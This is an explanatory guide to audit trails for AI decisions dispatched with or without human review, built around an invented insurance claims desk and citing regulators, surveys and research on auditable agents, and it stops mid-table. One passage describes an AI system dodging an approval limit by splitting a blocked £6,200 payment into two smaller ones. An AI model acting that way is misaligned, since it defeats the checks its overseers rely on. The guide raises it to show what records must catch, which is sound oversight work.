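# Keeping an Audit Trail for AI Decisions With and Without Human Review

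## Two ways to dispatch an AI decision, and what a record is for

An audit trail for AI decisions is an ordered, protected set of records from which someone who was not there can work out what an AI system decided in a particular case, on what information, under which rules and on whose authority. Insurers, banks, retailers, online platforms and software teams use AI systems to decide in bulk whether to pay a claim, refuse a refund, take down a post, send a message or accept a change to a program. Some of these decisions take effect only after a person approves them, while others take effect without human review. The organisation has to answer for both kinds, sometimes months later and to someone with a grievance, so it needs equally good evidence for both.

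A decision item is a single case that the AI system decides, such as a claim or a message. Dispatch is the moment the decision takes effect outside the system, such as when a letter goes out, money moves, or a post comes down. In human-checkpoint mode, a person must approve the item before dispatch, while in autonomous mode the item is dispatched without a person looking at it first.

Under this test, a manager who approves a rule such as "pay any windscreen claim under £300" has not approved the claims later paid under it, so those claims go out in autonomous mode. A claim also goes out in autonomous mode if a clerk checks it the day after payment, or if a timer releases it from a reviewer's queue before anyone opens it.

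A hypothetical insurer handles 10,000 claims a day. An AI system reads each claim and decides whether to pay it, decline it or ask for more documents. People review 2,000 of these decisions before they are sent, and the other 8,000 go out unreviewed. If a review takes three minutes, reviewing every decision would take 500 hours a day, while reviewing 2,000 takes 100. At seven working hours per reviewer, the insurer would need about 71 reviewers instead of about 14. It could also spread the 100 hours over all 10,000 claims, but each would then get 36 seconds, which is too short for a proper review.

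Real systems mix the two modes in this way, and they also move items between them. The invented desk has a versioned routing rule that sends each item either to a reviewer or to autonomous dispatch. A fraud alert may move a small claim from autonomous dispatch to review minutes before payment. After a quiet quarter, the insurer may raise the value below which claims skip review, switching a thousand claims a day to autonomous dispatch overnight. Because the mode can vary by item and by day, it has to be recorded for each item.

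### The two modes on a scale of autonomy

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) studies AI in retail finance for the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the person still does.

| Level | The person's role | Example in the review | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI summarises product terms on request | Neither: the person decides and acts |
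| 2 | Collaborator | AI compares savings products with the user's input | Neither: person and AI work it out together |
| 3 | Consultant | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | Neither: AI leads, the person gives guidance |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval | Human-checkpoint |
| 5 | Observer | AI executes approved actions and logs activity for review | Autonomous |

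The levels don't match the modes exactly. At level 4 the person authorises key steps, so the system may still take minor actions on its own. A level also describes a whole use of AI, while each item has its own mode. The invented claims desk operates at level 4 for 2,000 claims and at level 5 for 8,000, on the same day and with the same model.

Mills associates level 5 with deeper risks around consent, accountability, auditability and redress, because the person at that level sets limits in advance and looks at outcomes afterwards, without making each decision. The review's example of level 5 includes a log of activity, which the observer needs to see what the system did.

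None of this means a person must approve every decision. Mills expects firms to automate more when tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls when actions are high in value or material to a customer's outcome. A firm may ask for approval before an action, have someone supervise the workflow as it runs, or have people review only exceptions. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, Hong Kong's securities regulator similarly wants controls in proportion to an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not require human approval of every output or action.

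Firms do, however, have to know where their systems stand on the scale of autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports guidance in which the FCA says it expects firms to demonstrate that they understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have". If a thousand of an insurer's claims change mode overnight, the insurer can hardly demonstrate this from a policy document, so it needs a record of each claim's mode.

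### How far firms have gone

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published jointly with the FCA on 26 October, reports the fourth survey in their series. The survey covered AI agents, which are systems that connect a model to tools and permissions so that it can take steps as well as give answers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which held the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

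Firms could report more than one kind of use. About 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that can act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

The headline figure of 2% is not the share of firms that let AI decisions out unreviewed, because autonomous mode does not require a broadly autonomous agent. A system that pays small claims under a fixed rule, with no person looking at them, belongs among the 46%. That figure does not measure how many firms let an agent do anything of consequence to a customer, since an action within predefined rules may be as minor as opening an internal ticket. According to DIGIT, at most 9% of firms use agents, or expect to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments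 or approve customer outcomes. Automated messages to customers, each of which is also a decision item, are more common. Agents already handled them at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned deployments.

The sample is only 105 firms, so one percentage point is about one firm and the 2% is two firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, and that changes in who answered and what they answered make comparison with the 2024 survey uncertain. Shares of firms also reveal little about shares of decisions, because one big insurer whose routing rule lets many decisions skip review could dispatch more unreviewed decisions than fifty small firms together. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the ten largest respondents accounted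 for 43% of all reported AI systems.

Broader surveys with vaguer questions report higher figures. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a press release on a poll of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, reports that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve "material business decisions" and 21% let them initiate financial transactions. The poll covered many industries, and "material" can be read broadly, so the 41% does not contradict the 9%. Dispatching consequential decisions without review is probably still a minority practice in British finance and may be more common elsewhere.

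More important for record-keeping, DIGIT reported that 94% of the British survey's full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Lewis Silkin likewise found that controls were stronger before deployment than after it. This imbalance is tolerable as long as a person reviews each decision before it takes effect. In autonomous mode, people scrutinise individual decisions only afterwards, and these firms' controls are weakest at that stage.

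### Logs, trails, explanations and accountability

People often confuse half a dozen similar-sounding terms in this area. Suppose the hypothetical insurance desk declines a claim for a flooded kitchen.

A log is a list of technical events that software writes as it works. For example, an entry might record that the system called the model at 10:42 and that the call succeeded in 1.9 seconds. Engineers use logs to find faults, but even a long log may be useless for settling a dispute. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on systems that act through software tools, gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The log shows that the call took place but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

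A decision record is the structured entry for one item. For the kitchen claim, it holds the documents the system read, the versions of the model and the rules, the decision, the reasons, the mode, the reviewer if there was one, and the outcome. The audit trail is the ordered, protected collection of these records and the approvals and rules they refer to. An investigator can use it to trace the declined claim to the wording of the flood rule in force that morning, and then to the manager who approved that wording.

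An explanation is an account of why a claim failed, and it may be wrong even if it is fluent. Even a correct explanation does not show that the letter went out or that the letter gave the same reason. Monitoring tracks decisions as they happen to detect problems, such as a rise in the share of declined claims from 12% to 19% on Tuesday. A good monitor may raise an alarm within the hour, but the percentage does not identify the people whose claims were wrongly declined, and the insurer has to find them before it can pay them.

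Nian and colleagues treat accountability as the goal, which a system meets when an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this, and auditing is the work of going through that evidence. Their five conditions for auditability concern what happened, in what context, whether the system complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is sound. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

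The claim is close to true by definition in their sense of accountability, but too strong in the everyday sense, where accountability means that somebody bears the consequences. Four British regulators said in a joint statement on personal AI agents, summarised by Legal 500, that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. An insurer with poor records still has the same obligations to its customers, but it loses the ability to show that it acted properly and to find its own mistakes. Customers also lose the evidence that would prove their complaints. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found firms without formal processes to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI, and traced gaps in auditability and documentation to that.

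### What goes missing with the reviewer

Now suppose that a reviewer at the invented desk approved the decision to decline the kitchen claim, and the claimant complains six weeks later. The decision record contains only "declined, code 14". When a supervisor asks about the case, the reviewer remembers it because the photographs showed old water stains, and still has a note of a phone call with the plumber. The insurer can answer the complaint, but almost nothing in its answer comes from the system. The reviewer's notes and memory had been serving as part of the record, though nobody had planned it.

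If the same claim is handled in autonomous mode, the record still reads "declined, code 14", but there is nobody to ask about it. The insurer can put the claim to the model again, but it will get a new text written six weeks after the decision, possibly by a newer version of the model. When the organisation removes the review, it loses a check on the decision, as everyone expects, but it also loses a witness who saw the claim before the decision went out. Checking a sample of unreviewed claims later can make up for part of the missing check, but it cannot supply that witness.

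Human reviewers are usually poor witnesses to their past decisions. Each of the 14 reviewers handles about 143 claims a day. Few of them will recall a particular kitchen after six weeks, and some will have left the company. Mills also warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. This is a reason to keep better records in human-checkpoint mode, but it doesn't justify weaker ones in autonomous mode. A sensible standard for both modes is a record that would suffice if nobody remembered anything.

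This is harder because firms tend to begin with human review and relax it as their confidence grows. They design the record while reviewers are filling its gaps, so the gaps become visible only after the reviewers have gone. An insurer that then adds a missing field still cannot recover what the system read when it made earlier decisions. According to National Law Review, the FCA saw a related pattern in which some firms deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, and adding it afterwards left gaps in accountability.

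A faulty rule does more harm when a system decides many claims. Suppose a fault in the invented desk's flood rule makes the system wrongly decline 3% of all claims, which is 300 a day and 6,000 in twenty working days. If these claims go to review at the same rate as the others, reviewers see 60 of them a day. Each reviewer gets about four, among 143 claims that look much the same. If the routing rule picks out expensive claims and the faulty declines are all small, reviewers see none. A human claims handler who misread the flood clause would get only their own claims wrong. Colleagues who read it correctly would be paying out on identical cases, so someone might eventually notice the disagreement. Software can apply a faulty rule the same way to every claim, so there may be no such disagreement to notice.

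The people who receive the decisions are badly placed to notice either. Each of the 6,000 has one letter with a plausible reason in it. They do not know each other, and privacy rightly keeps them from reading each other's files. The opposite fault is just as hard for them to see. Mills notes that models may give different answers to similar questions, and that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. Both faults show up only when someone compares many cases, and only the organisation holds them all. It can compare them if the records have the same fields whether or not a person reviewed the claim. If the reviewed claims have full records and the unreviewed ones have a line each, four fifths of the evidence is missing.

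The routine nature of most unreviewed claims is a good reason to save reviewers' time, since each review takes three minutes, but a much weaker reason to keep less complete records. At 50 kilobytes each, an invented but plausible size, 10,000 records take up half a gigabyte a day. Personal data in the records is a more serious concern, and a reason to choose the fields with care. But the routing rule classifies a claim as routine before anyone looks at it. To find out whether the rule was wrong about the kitchen, an auditor needs the record of a claim that the rule exempted from review.

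## One decision record for both modes

The simplest way to get equal evidence from both modes is to send every decision through one dispatch point in the software before it takes effect. There, the software creates the same kind of decision record whether a reviewer approves the claim or nobody looks at it.

### From proposal to outcome

The invented claims desk handles each claim in six steps:

1. The AI system reads the claim and produces a decision, such as "decline". So far this is only a proposal, and nothing has reached the customer.
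2. The software opens a decision record. It stores the proposal and its reasons, what the system read, and the versions of the model and rules.
3. The software applies the routing rule and writes down the resulting mode, with the version of the rule.
4. In human-checkpoint mode, a reviewer approves, changes or rejects the proposal. In autonomous mode, the software releases the claim under the rule that exempts it from review.
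5. The software writes a release entry, which identifies the person or rule that released the claim, and waits until the storage system confirms that it has the entry.
6. The software sends the letter or the payment instruction. It then adds the outcome, such as the bank's confirmation.

The modes differ only in the fourth step. A reviewer who rejects a proposal also leaves a record, even though nothing is sent, because the desk will want to know how often its reviewers disagree with the AI system.

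A claim can pass through the third step more than once. When a fraud alert moves a claim to review, the software adds a second routing entry and keeps the original, so an auditor can see the change and its cause. It also helps to give each claim an identifier on arrival, before the model runs. If 10,000 claims came in today and the desk has records for 9,994, the other six are either waiting for a decision or lost.

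All this works only if nothing can bypass the dispatch point. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program, also called Aegis, that intercepts an AI agent's calls to its tools and allows, blocks or holds each one before it runs. Yuan, Su and Zhao note that the program offers no defence against calls that bypass the software it is attached to. At the claims desk, an engineer might clear a backlog with a script that pays fifty claims directly through the bank's interface, leaving the desk with no decision records for those claims.

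The best protection is to give the dispatch software the only credentials for the bank and the print service. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea in a runtime for AI agents built at Amazon, where a tool cannot touch files, the network or the model without a token that the runtime issues. The desk can also compare the bank's list of payments with its own records each night, which would reveal the engineer's script by the next morning.

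### What goes wrong with two logs

If an insurer logs reviewed claims in the case-management system its reviewers already use and logs the rest in its AI platform, the two logs will soon record claims differently. One team might add a field for the prompt version that the other doesn't, or one system might store amounts in pounds and the other in pence. An analyst who wants to compare the 2,000 reviewed claims with the 8,000 unreviewed ones then has to work out which differences are in the decisions and which are only in the logging.

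Claims that change mode are even harder. Suppose a timer releases a claim from a reviewer's queue before anyone opens it. The review system still lists the claim as queued, and the AI platform has no entry for the release because the claim was supposed to go to a person.

With two logs, auditors also tend to treat a claim's absence from the review log as proof that nobody reviewed it, but the log may have lost the entry. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a ledger silently lost 9.66% of records when two writers added entries at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. These rates come from one implementation, and a well-configured database should lose far fewer records. But if the invented desk's review log lost 9.66% of its entries, about 193 of the day's 2,000 reviewed claims would look unreviewed.

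Merging the logs into one does not fix this, because the test already used a single ledger. The desk also has to control what writes to the log. In L3M, only one process adds entries to an agent's log, and every other part of the system sends messages to that process's queue. A database that handles simultaneous writes safely would also work. The ledger test also left 12 torn (partly written) lines. Software that reads a ledger may skip such lines without warning, so the desk should count them and raise an alarm if there are any.

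### Writing the release down before the effect

Suppose the software pays a £240 windscreen claim and then writes the record. If it crashes in between, the customer has the money but the desk has no record of the release. When the software restarts, it finds a claim that appears unreleased and may pay it again. If the software writes the release entry before paying, the same crash leaves an entry without an outcome. The desk can list all such entries and ask the bank whether each claim was paid.

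Writing the record before acting therefore makes the uncertainty visible but does not remove it. Eisenach and colleagues' runtime stores each record before anything it authorises leaves the process, so a restarted process can continue from the records. They point out that acting and recording the result are still two operations. If the process crashes between them, the outside service has to establish whether the action happened or accept a safe retry. For payments, a safe retry means that the sender attaches the same identifier to both attempts and the bank carries out only one. A print service may have no such arrangement, so the desk must risk sending either two letters or none, and sending two is usually less harmful.

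The order also matters as evidence. Sharif (2026) argues in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed format for logging what AI agents do, that an entry written after an action documents the action but cannot prove that any check came before it. Developers who built software on the format pointed out that its first version had no rule about this, and the August version requires each entry to state whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action. This label is only a claim by whoever wrote the entry, so it needs support from trustworthy clocks and protected storage.

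Under this arrangement, the desk cannot dispatch anything if the storage system fails. An insurer can tolerate an hour's delay to its claims, but a platform that needs to remove a violent live video may not be willing to wait. The platform could write the entry to a disk on the same machine, remove the video, and copy the entry to the main store later. The entry would still be written before the video is removed, but it would be at greater risk of being lost until it is copied.

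### What the record contains

The two invented records below have the same fields. The kitchen claim is for £6,200, and the desk's rules require a person to review every claim above £5,000. The windscreen claim is small enough to skip review.

| Field | Purpose | Kitchen claim | Windscreen claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item identifier | Joins all entries about the claim | K-4471 | W-8820 |
| Amount claimed | Lets an auditor test rules about value | £6,200 | £240 |
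| Input | Shows what the system received | Fingerprints of the form and six photographs | Fingerprints of the form and the repair invoice |
| Versions | Identify the model, prompt and policy in use | Model 5.2, prompt 31, flood policy 9 | Model 5.2, prompt 31, glass policy 4 |
| Sources retrieved | Show which texts the system looked up | Flood clause 7 | Glass clause 2 |
| Tool calls | Show what the system asked other software | Rainfall lookup, with place, date and result | Invoice check, with number and result |
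| Decision | Separates the proposal from the final decision | Proposed: decline. Final: decline | Proposed: pay. Final: pay |
| Reasons | Preserve the explanation from the time | Damage older than the leak | Glass covered, invoice valid |
| Mode | Shows how the claim went out | Human-checkpoint | Autonomous |
| Routing rule | Explains why it had that mode | Rule 12, version 7 | Rule 3, version 7 |
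| Human review before dispatch | States whether a person looked | Yes, review event R-903 | None |
| Released by | Identifies who or what let it out | Reviewer 08 | Rule 3, version 7, approved by the claims manager |
| Times | Establish the order of events | Proposed 10:42:05, released 11:15:41, sent 11:16:02 | Proposed 10:42:09, released 10:42:10, sent 10:42:12 |
| Outcome | Shows what happened outside the system | Print service confirmed the letter | Bank confirmed the payment |
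| Later correction | Links to any change of decision | None as of 30 April | None as of 30 April |

The prompt is the set of written instructions the insurer gives the model with each claim. A small change in wording can alter many decisions, so the desk has to keep every version and record which one it used. The same applies to the model, which a supplier may update without changing its name.

A fingerprint is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The desk can use it to check that a photograph produced in June is the one the system read in March. Nobody can rebuild the photograph from the fingerprint, so the desk still has to keep the original for as long as it may have to explain the decision.

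The sources field can show whether an error came from the search or the model. Suppose the system looked up the flood clause in an older policy that the customer no longer has. The model may have applied that clause correctly, so the error lies in the search. Without this field, an investigator would probably blame the model and waste a week fixing the wrong part of the system.

The outcome needs its own field because an approved payment can still fail, for example if the bank rejects the account number. If the desk later reverses a decision, it adds a new entry that points to the original and leaves the original unchanged, so an auditor can see what the customer was told at each date.

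### "No human reviewed this" as a stated value

If the desk had left the review field empty for the windscreen claim, an auditor could not have told whether the claim went out without review, as planned, or whether somebody reviewed it and the software failed to log the review. In the second case, the desk would have a broken log and no record of the reviewer's work.

Nian and colleagues run into the same ambiguity when they measure how much of an agent's activity a trail covers. Their measure does not distinguish a stage that never took place from one the system failed to record. They suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each stage, and treat the measurement as an open problem. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) presents a mathematical design with no empty slots. Each ruling on a proposed action adds exactly one log entry, whose witness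 slot holds either an identifier or the explicit value "None". The proof concerns the form of the log, so it does not establish that the recorded value is true.

A stated value can be false if the software fills it in by default. Suppose the database writes "none" in the review field of every new record and replaces it when a review arrives. If the review system then fails, the record of a reviewed claim still contains "none", which is worse than an empty field because it looks like evidence that no one reviewed the claim. The desk should start the field at "not yet determined" and let the release step write the final value. The software writes "none" only when it releases a claim under a rule, and it does not dispatch any claim whose review field is still undetermined.

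### Five conditions for an auditable system

An auditor can use Nian and colleagues' five conditions to test whether such a record is good enough. Each condition corresponds to a part of the auditor's verdict. The examples come from the invented desk.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the desk could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The trail lists a rainfall lookup but omits the place and date |
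| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The trail lists two payments but omits the blocked attempt before them |
| Policy checkability | Did the system comply with policy? | The trail has no field for approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The trail identifies the AI agent but not the manager who approved the rule |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | An administrator can edit old records without leaving a trace |

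Incomplete lifecycle coverage can hide serious misconduct. For example, an AI system might try to pay a £6,200 claim without approval and be blocked by the payment tool. It might then make two payments of £3,100, each below the approval limit. Each payment looks proper on its own. An auditor can detect the evasion only if the trail includes the blocked attempt and links all three events with one item identifier.

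Each condition has its own measures. For action recoverability, Nian and colleagues calculate the share of relevant actions that appear in the trail (coverage) and the average share of necessary fields preserved for those actions (fidelity). If the trail lists all ten actions in the kitchen claim but only two of the five necessary fields for each, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 40%. For lifecycle coverage, they calculate the share of stages in the trail and the amount of activity in the missing stages, because a missing stage may have lasted one step or a thousand. The other measures are the share of rules that an auditor can check, the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the strength of the protection against alteration.

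A system qualifies as auditable when seven of these measures meet thresholds that suit the deployment. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds, so a firm could choose low ones and declare its system auditable. They also haven't yet fully audited a deployed system under all five conditions. The framework is most useful as a list of separate ways to fail, since a firm may do well on four conditions and still fail the fifth.

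### How one missing field blocks a whole class of checks

The third condition leads to their most practical result. They consider rules that software can check, and allow three verdicts: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the auditor cannot tell from the trail.

The desk's rule requires a person to approve claims above £5,000 before dispatch. An auditor checking this rule needs the amount, the approver, the time of approval and the time of dispatch. The kitchen claim complies, because a reviewer approved it at 11:15 and the letter went out a few seconds later. If the record had "none" under human review, the claim would violate the rule. If the record had no field for approval, the auditor could not tell whether the claim complied.

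Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if the relevant steps in the trail together preserve every field the rule requires. If even one field is missing, the rule is undecidable. The proof takes only a few lines, and they say the result is not deep. Its consequence is still easy to overlook, because a firm with millions of log entries naturally assumes that they contain the answer.

If the record doesn't identify the approver, the desk cannot check any rule that depends on that field. It cannot show that two people approved each claim above £50,000, that no reviewer approved a relative's claim, or that new staff stayed within their limits. If 400 claims a day exceed £5,000, nobody will be able to verify the approval of 8,000 claims after twenty working days.

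The definition is stricter than it needs to be. A £240 windscreen claim satisfies the £5,000 rule whether or not anyone approved it, but the definition makes even this case undecidable because the approval field is missing. A sensible checker would pass the small claims and leave only the large ones undecided. This would not help the insurer much, because the large claims are the reason for the rule.

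The fields can be in different entries, such as the approval in one and the payment in another, as long as the item identifier links them. An insurer can therefore design its record by listing the rules it may have to prove it followed, then the fields each rule requires. This also gives it a reason to leave out personal data that isn't needed for any rule or explanation.

Nian and colleagues limit the result to mechanical rules, such as requiring approval for claims above £5,000. Whether the desk treated a customer fairly is a matter of judgment, which a complete record can inform but not settle.

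### What the extra step costs in time

A check before every action makes the system slower. Nian and colleagues argue that the delay is small, citing the test of Aegis in which Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive tool calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, rising to 14.7 at the 95th percentile and 23.1 at the 99th. The language model itself commonly takes between one and thirty seconds. At the invented desk, 8.3 milliseconds on each of 10,000 claims adds up to 83 seconds a day. If each claim involved six tool calls, the total would be a little over eight minutes.

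Yuan and colleagues ran the test on a local deployment, so these figures do not include the delay between distant data centres. They made the calls consecutively, so the results are little guide to how Aegis performs when hundreds of agents make calls at once. Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, but they do not report separate timings for each. Their chart also gives a 95th-percentile time of 16.1 milliseconds, which differs slightly from the figure in their text.

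The timed steps were extracting the call, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying it and evaluating the rules. Signing and storing the record are not listed, although the software must wait for storage before it dispatches anything. Sharif separately estimates about 2 milliseconds to prepare and sign an entry, and 50 to 200 milliseconds to obtain a timestamp from an outside authority. Human review adds further time. Aegis checks for an operator's decision every two seconds and times out after five minutes, so it would not suit a claims desk where cases wait for hours.

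All these numbers come from people with an interest in the result. *Auditable Agents*, which Yuan and Zhao co-wrote, acknowledges that its evidence relies on the team's own tools. Even so, a claims desk could accept a delay a hundred times longer than the median. Delay is a poor reason not to keep a proper record, except in fields such as high-speed trading, where milliseconds matter.

### Published formats

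An organisation does not have to invent its record from nothing, but no published format yet covers everything a two-mode desk needs.

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not an IETF standard. Individuals can submit such drafts, and each expires within six months. The IETF's status page lists the March version of Sharif's text as an individual document without a stream, which means no part of the organisation has taken it up. The August version expires on 19 February 2027.

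The draft has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its version, the type of action, the outcome, and a link to the previous entry. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it requires an entry before any action that moves money, sends a message or changes outside data, and another should follow with the result. In Sharif's worked example, an agent makes a £500 payment and leaves six entries: the start of the session, a sanctions check, its answer, the authorisation, the payment and the end of the session. "Success" means that the agent had permission to proceed if the entry comes before an action, and that the action worked if it comes afterwards, so an analyst who ignores the difference will count authorisations as payments.

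The £5,000 rule exposes two larger gaps in the draft. The amount is not a mandatory field, and in the example it appears only in an optional field for an action's estimated cost. The field for human involvement is also optional. It is present when a person "intervened in or overrode" the agent's action, and it has no value for "nobody reviewed this". An unreviewed payment and a payment whose approval record was lost could therefore leave identical trails, both valid under the draft. An insurer could fix this by adding its own fields, which the format allows.

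The draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail and uses fingerprints in their place. This protects privacy and keeps entries small, roughly 500 to 2,000 bytes. Investigators then need a separate store to see the documents themselves, and the draft lets each organisation decide whether to keep one.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many engineering teams use to monitor software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span represents one call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to agents. The conventions use common names for things such as the model, so a firm can combine data from different suppliers' products without translating each product's data.

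Both documents have the status "Development", and their field names still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. A search across a year of records would have to include both names. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, recommends adopting the conventions and tracking their versions. An audit trail that uses the conventions should store the version with each record.

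The conventions also serve a different purpose from an audit trail. According to OpenObserve, another monitoring company, they leave out the text of prompts and responses by default because it may be sensitive. That is reasonable for engineers looking for slow calls, but an auditor often needs the text. Engineers also often keep only a sample of spans to save money, whereas an audit trail must include every item. A single claim may produce a dozen spans, none of which is the decision. The desk can use spans as supporting detail if it puts the item identifier on each one, but it still needs a decision record to hold the mode, the routing rule and the release.

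### Can human review replace the record?

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, uses its guidance *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* to set out four tiers for how much to keep, and asks firms to choose one for each use of AI.

| Tier | Recommended uses | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work with human oversight; software development with code review | Basic security logs and a written risk analysis |
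| 1 | Moderate stakes; development and testing | Data sources, times, tool calls and outcomes |
| 2 | Customer-facing decisions; regulated activities that require explanation | Also the reasons, logged before each tool call |
| 3 | High-risk transactions; fully autonomous systems | Also the full context, with protection against undetected changes |

At FINOS's Tier 0, "Human-in-the-loop controls replace detailed audit trails". This contradicts the principle of keeping equal records in both modes, but FINOS has a serious reason for it. A detailed trail is a second copy of everything the AI system read, and someone may steal it. If the decisions are minor and a person checks each one, the copy may do more harm than good. FINOS also requires the firm to write down its risk analysis, so omitting the detailed trail is at least a deliberate choice.

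The argument works best for code. A programmer's AI assistant may read confidential source code and passwords, which nobody wants in a log. Colleagues review each change, and the version-control system records the change, the reviewer's name and the time of approval. Anyone can read the code a year later and judge whether it was sound. So even if the firm keeps none of the prompts, it has a good record of what took effect and who approved it.

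A claims desk has no such second system unless somebody builds one. If it applied Tier 0 to its 2,000 reviewed claims, it would discard the details of its largest cases, since the rules send those to people. It could not show that every claim above £5,000 had approval. Before moving another thousand claims a day to autonomous dispatch, the insurer should also know how often reviewers corrected the AI system on claims of that kind, and it can learn that only from records of reviewed claims.

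FINOS would place the desk above Tier 0, probably at Tier 2, because its claims decisions are customer-facing. FINOS also says that Tiers 0 and 1 don't meet the EU's record-keeping requirement for high-risk systems. But the tiers could lead a firm to keep thinner records for reviewed decisions, because Tier 0 relies on human oversight while Tier 3 is for fully autonomous systems. A desk that uses both modes should choose the tier its unreviewed claims require and apply it to all 10,000 claims.

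For low-stakes work, a firm can reduce the risk from leaks by deleting prompts and documents early, or never storing them, while keeping the identifier, versions, fingerprints, decision, mode, releasing person or rule, and times. A thief would learn far less from these fields than from a customer's photographs and letters, and the firm could still prove who approved what.

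## Recording the reasons for a decision

In the fictional claims desk's record of the flooded kitchen, the reasons field contains only "Damage older than the leak". If the claimant asks how the insurer reached that conclusion, the insurer can show what information the system had, quote the reasons the model gave at the time, or run the claim again and study what the model does. People call all three explanations, but each is evidence of something different.

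### Three things called an explanation

The basis of a decision consists of the inputs, the passages the system looked up, the results it got from other software, and the rule it applied. The recorded reasons are the explanation the model generated for the decision, which the software stores with it. A reconstructed account is an explanation that somebody works out later by running the model again, changing its inputs, or examining its internal workings.

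| Explanation | In the kitchen claim | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Claim form, six photographs, flood clause 7, rainfall lookup | What the system had, and whether the facts and the rule support the decision | Which of these items tipped the decision |
| Recorded reasons | The model's text from 10:42 that morning | What justification existed before the letter went out | That the text describes the real cause |
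| Reconstructed account | The results of running the claim again six weeks later | How the model responds now when someone changes the file | What happened in the original run |

The basis is the strongest evidence, because software captures it without relying on the model's description of itself. But a file with a form, six photographs and a clause doesn't show which of them affected the decision. The recorded reasons appear to show this, and researchers have spent several years testing whether they do.

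A record becomes misleading when someone mixes the three. Suppose a supervisor runs the kitchen claim again after the complaint and pastes the new text into the reasons field. The record now contains a reason that did not exist when the insurer declined the claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a system for reviewing the work of AI agents, guards against a similar confusion. It preserves messages, tool calls and results as captured, and a separate AI agent then groups and links them. Kim and colleagues treat the captured records as evidence and the groups and links as interpretation. The desk can make a similar separation by storing any reconstructed account as a new, dated entry with its author's name.

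### Freezing the reasons before routing

The desk's software stores the proposal and its reasons before it applies the routing rule. Nobody knows at that point whether a person will review the claim, so nobody can write better explanations only for the claims that get reviewed. The software saves the text with a timestamp and fingerprint, and no later step can change it, even if a fraud alert sends the claim to a reviewer. An auditor can verify the order by checking that each claim's reasons have an earlier timestamp than its first routing entry.

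The model has to produce the reasons in the same run as the decision, and the prompt has to ask for them the same way every time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own behaviour, cites studies in which asking for an explanation, or adding the words "Please answer this question", made a model's predictions worse. If the desk asked for reasons only on claims bound for review, the two groups of claims would get different prompts, and a difference in decisions between the groups might come from the prompt.

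The prompt also should not reveal whether a person will read the model's text. A sentence such as "claims above £5,000 go to a reviewer" lets the model infer this from the amount. That may or may not change the text, but the model doesn't need the sentence to decide a claim.

The reasons for every item should follow the same format. At the invented claims desk, the record for each claim lists the rule, the facts that meet or fail it, the evidence for each fact, anything in the file that counts against the decision, and anything missing. The windscreen claim involves fewer facts than the kitchen claim, so its record is shorter, but it has the same parts.

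A reviewer who disagrees with the reasons, or knows something more, adds a new entry beside the model's text. If reviewers tidy the original, as they will want to, especially when it is clumsy, the desk can no longer tell which words came from the model or count how often its reasons were wrong. If the letter to the claimant words the reasons differently from both entries, the record needs that wording too.

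### One declined claim in both modes

In this format, the kitchen claim's five words become the summary line above a short list of statements, each of which points to a piece of evidence in the basis.

| Statement | Evidence | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy excludes damage that existed before the leak | Flood policy 9, clause 7 | Compare the statement with the clause |
| The claimant dates the leak to 3 March | Claim form | Read the form |
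| Dried stains run beneath the kitchen units | Photographs 2 and 5 | Look at them, or ask a surveyor |
| No heavy rain fell at the address that week | Rainfall lookup | Read the stored result |
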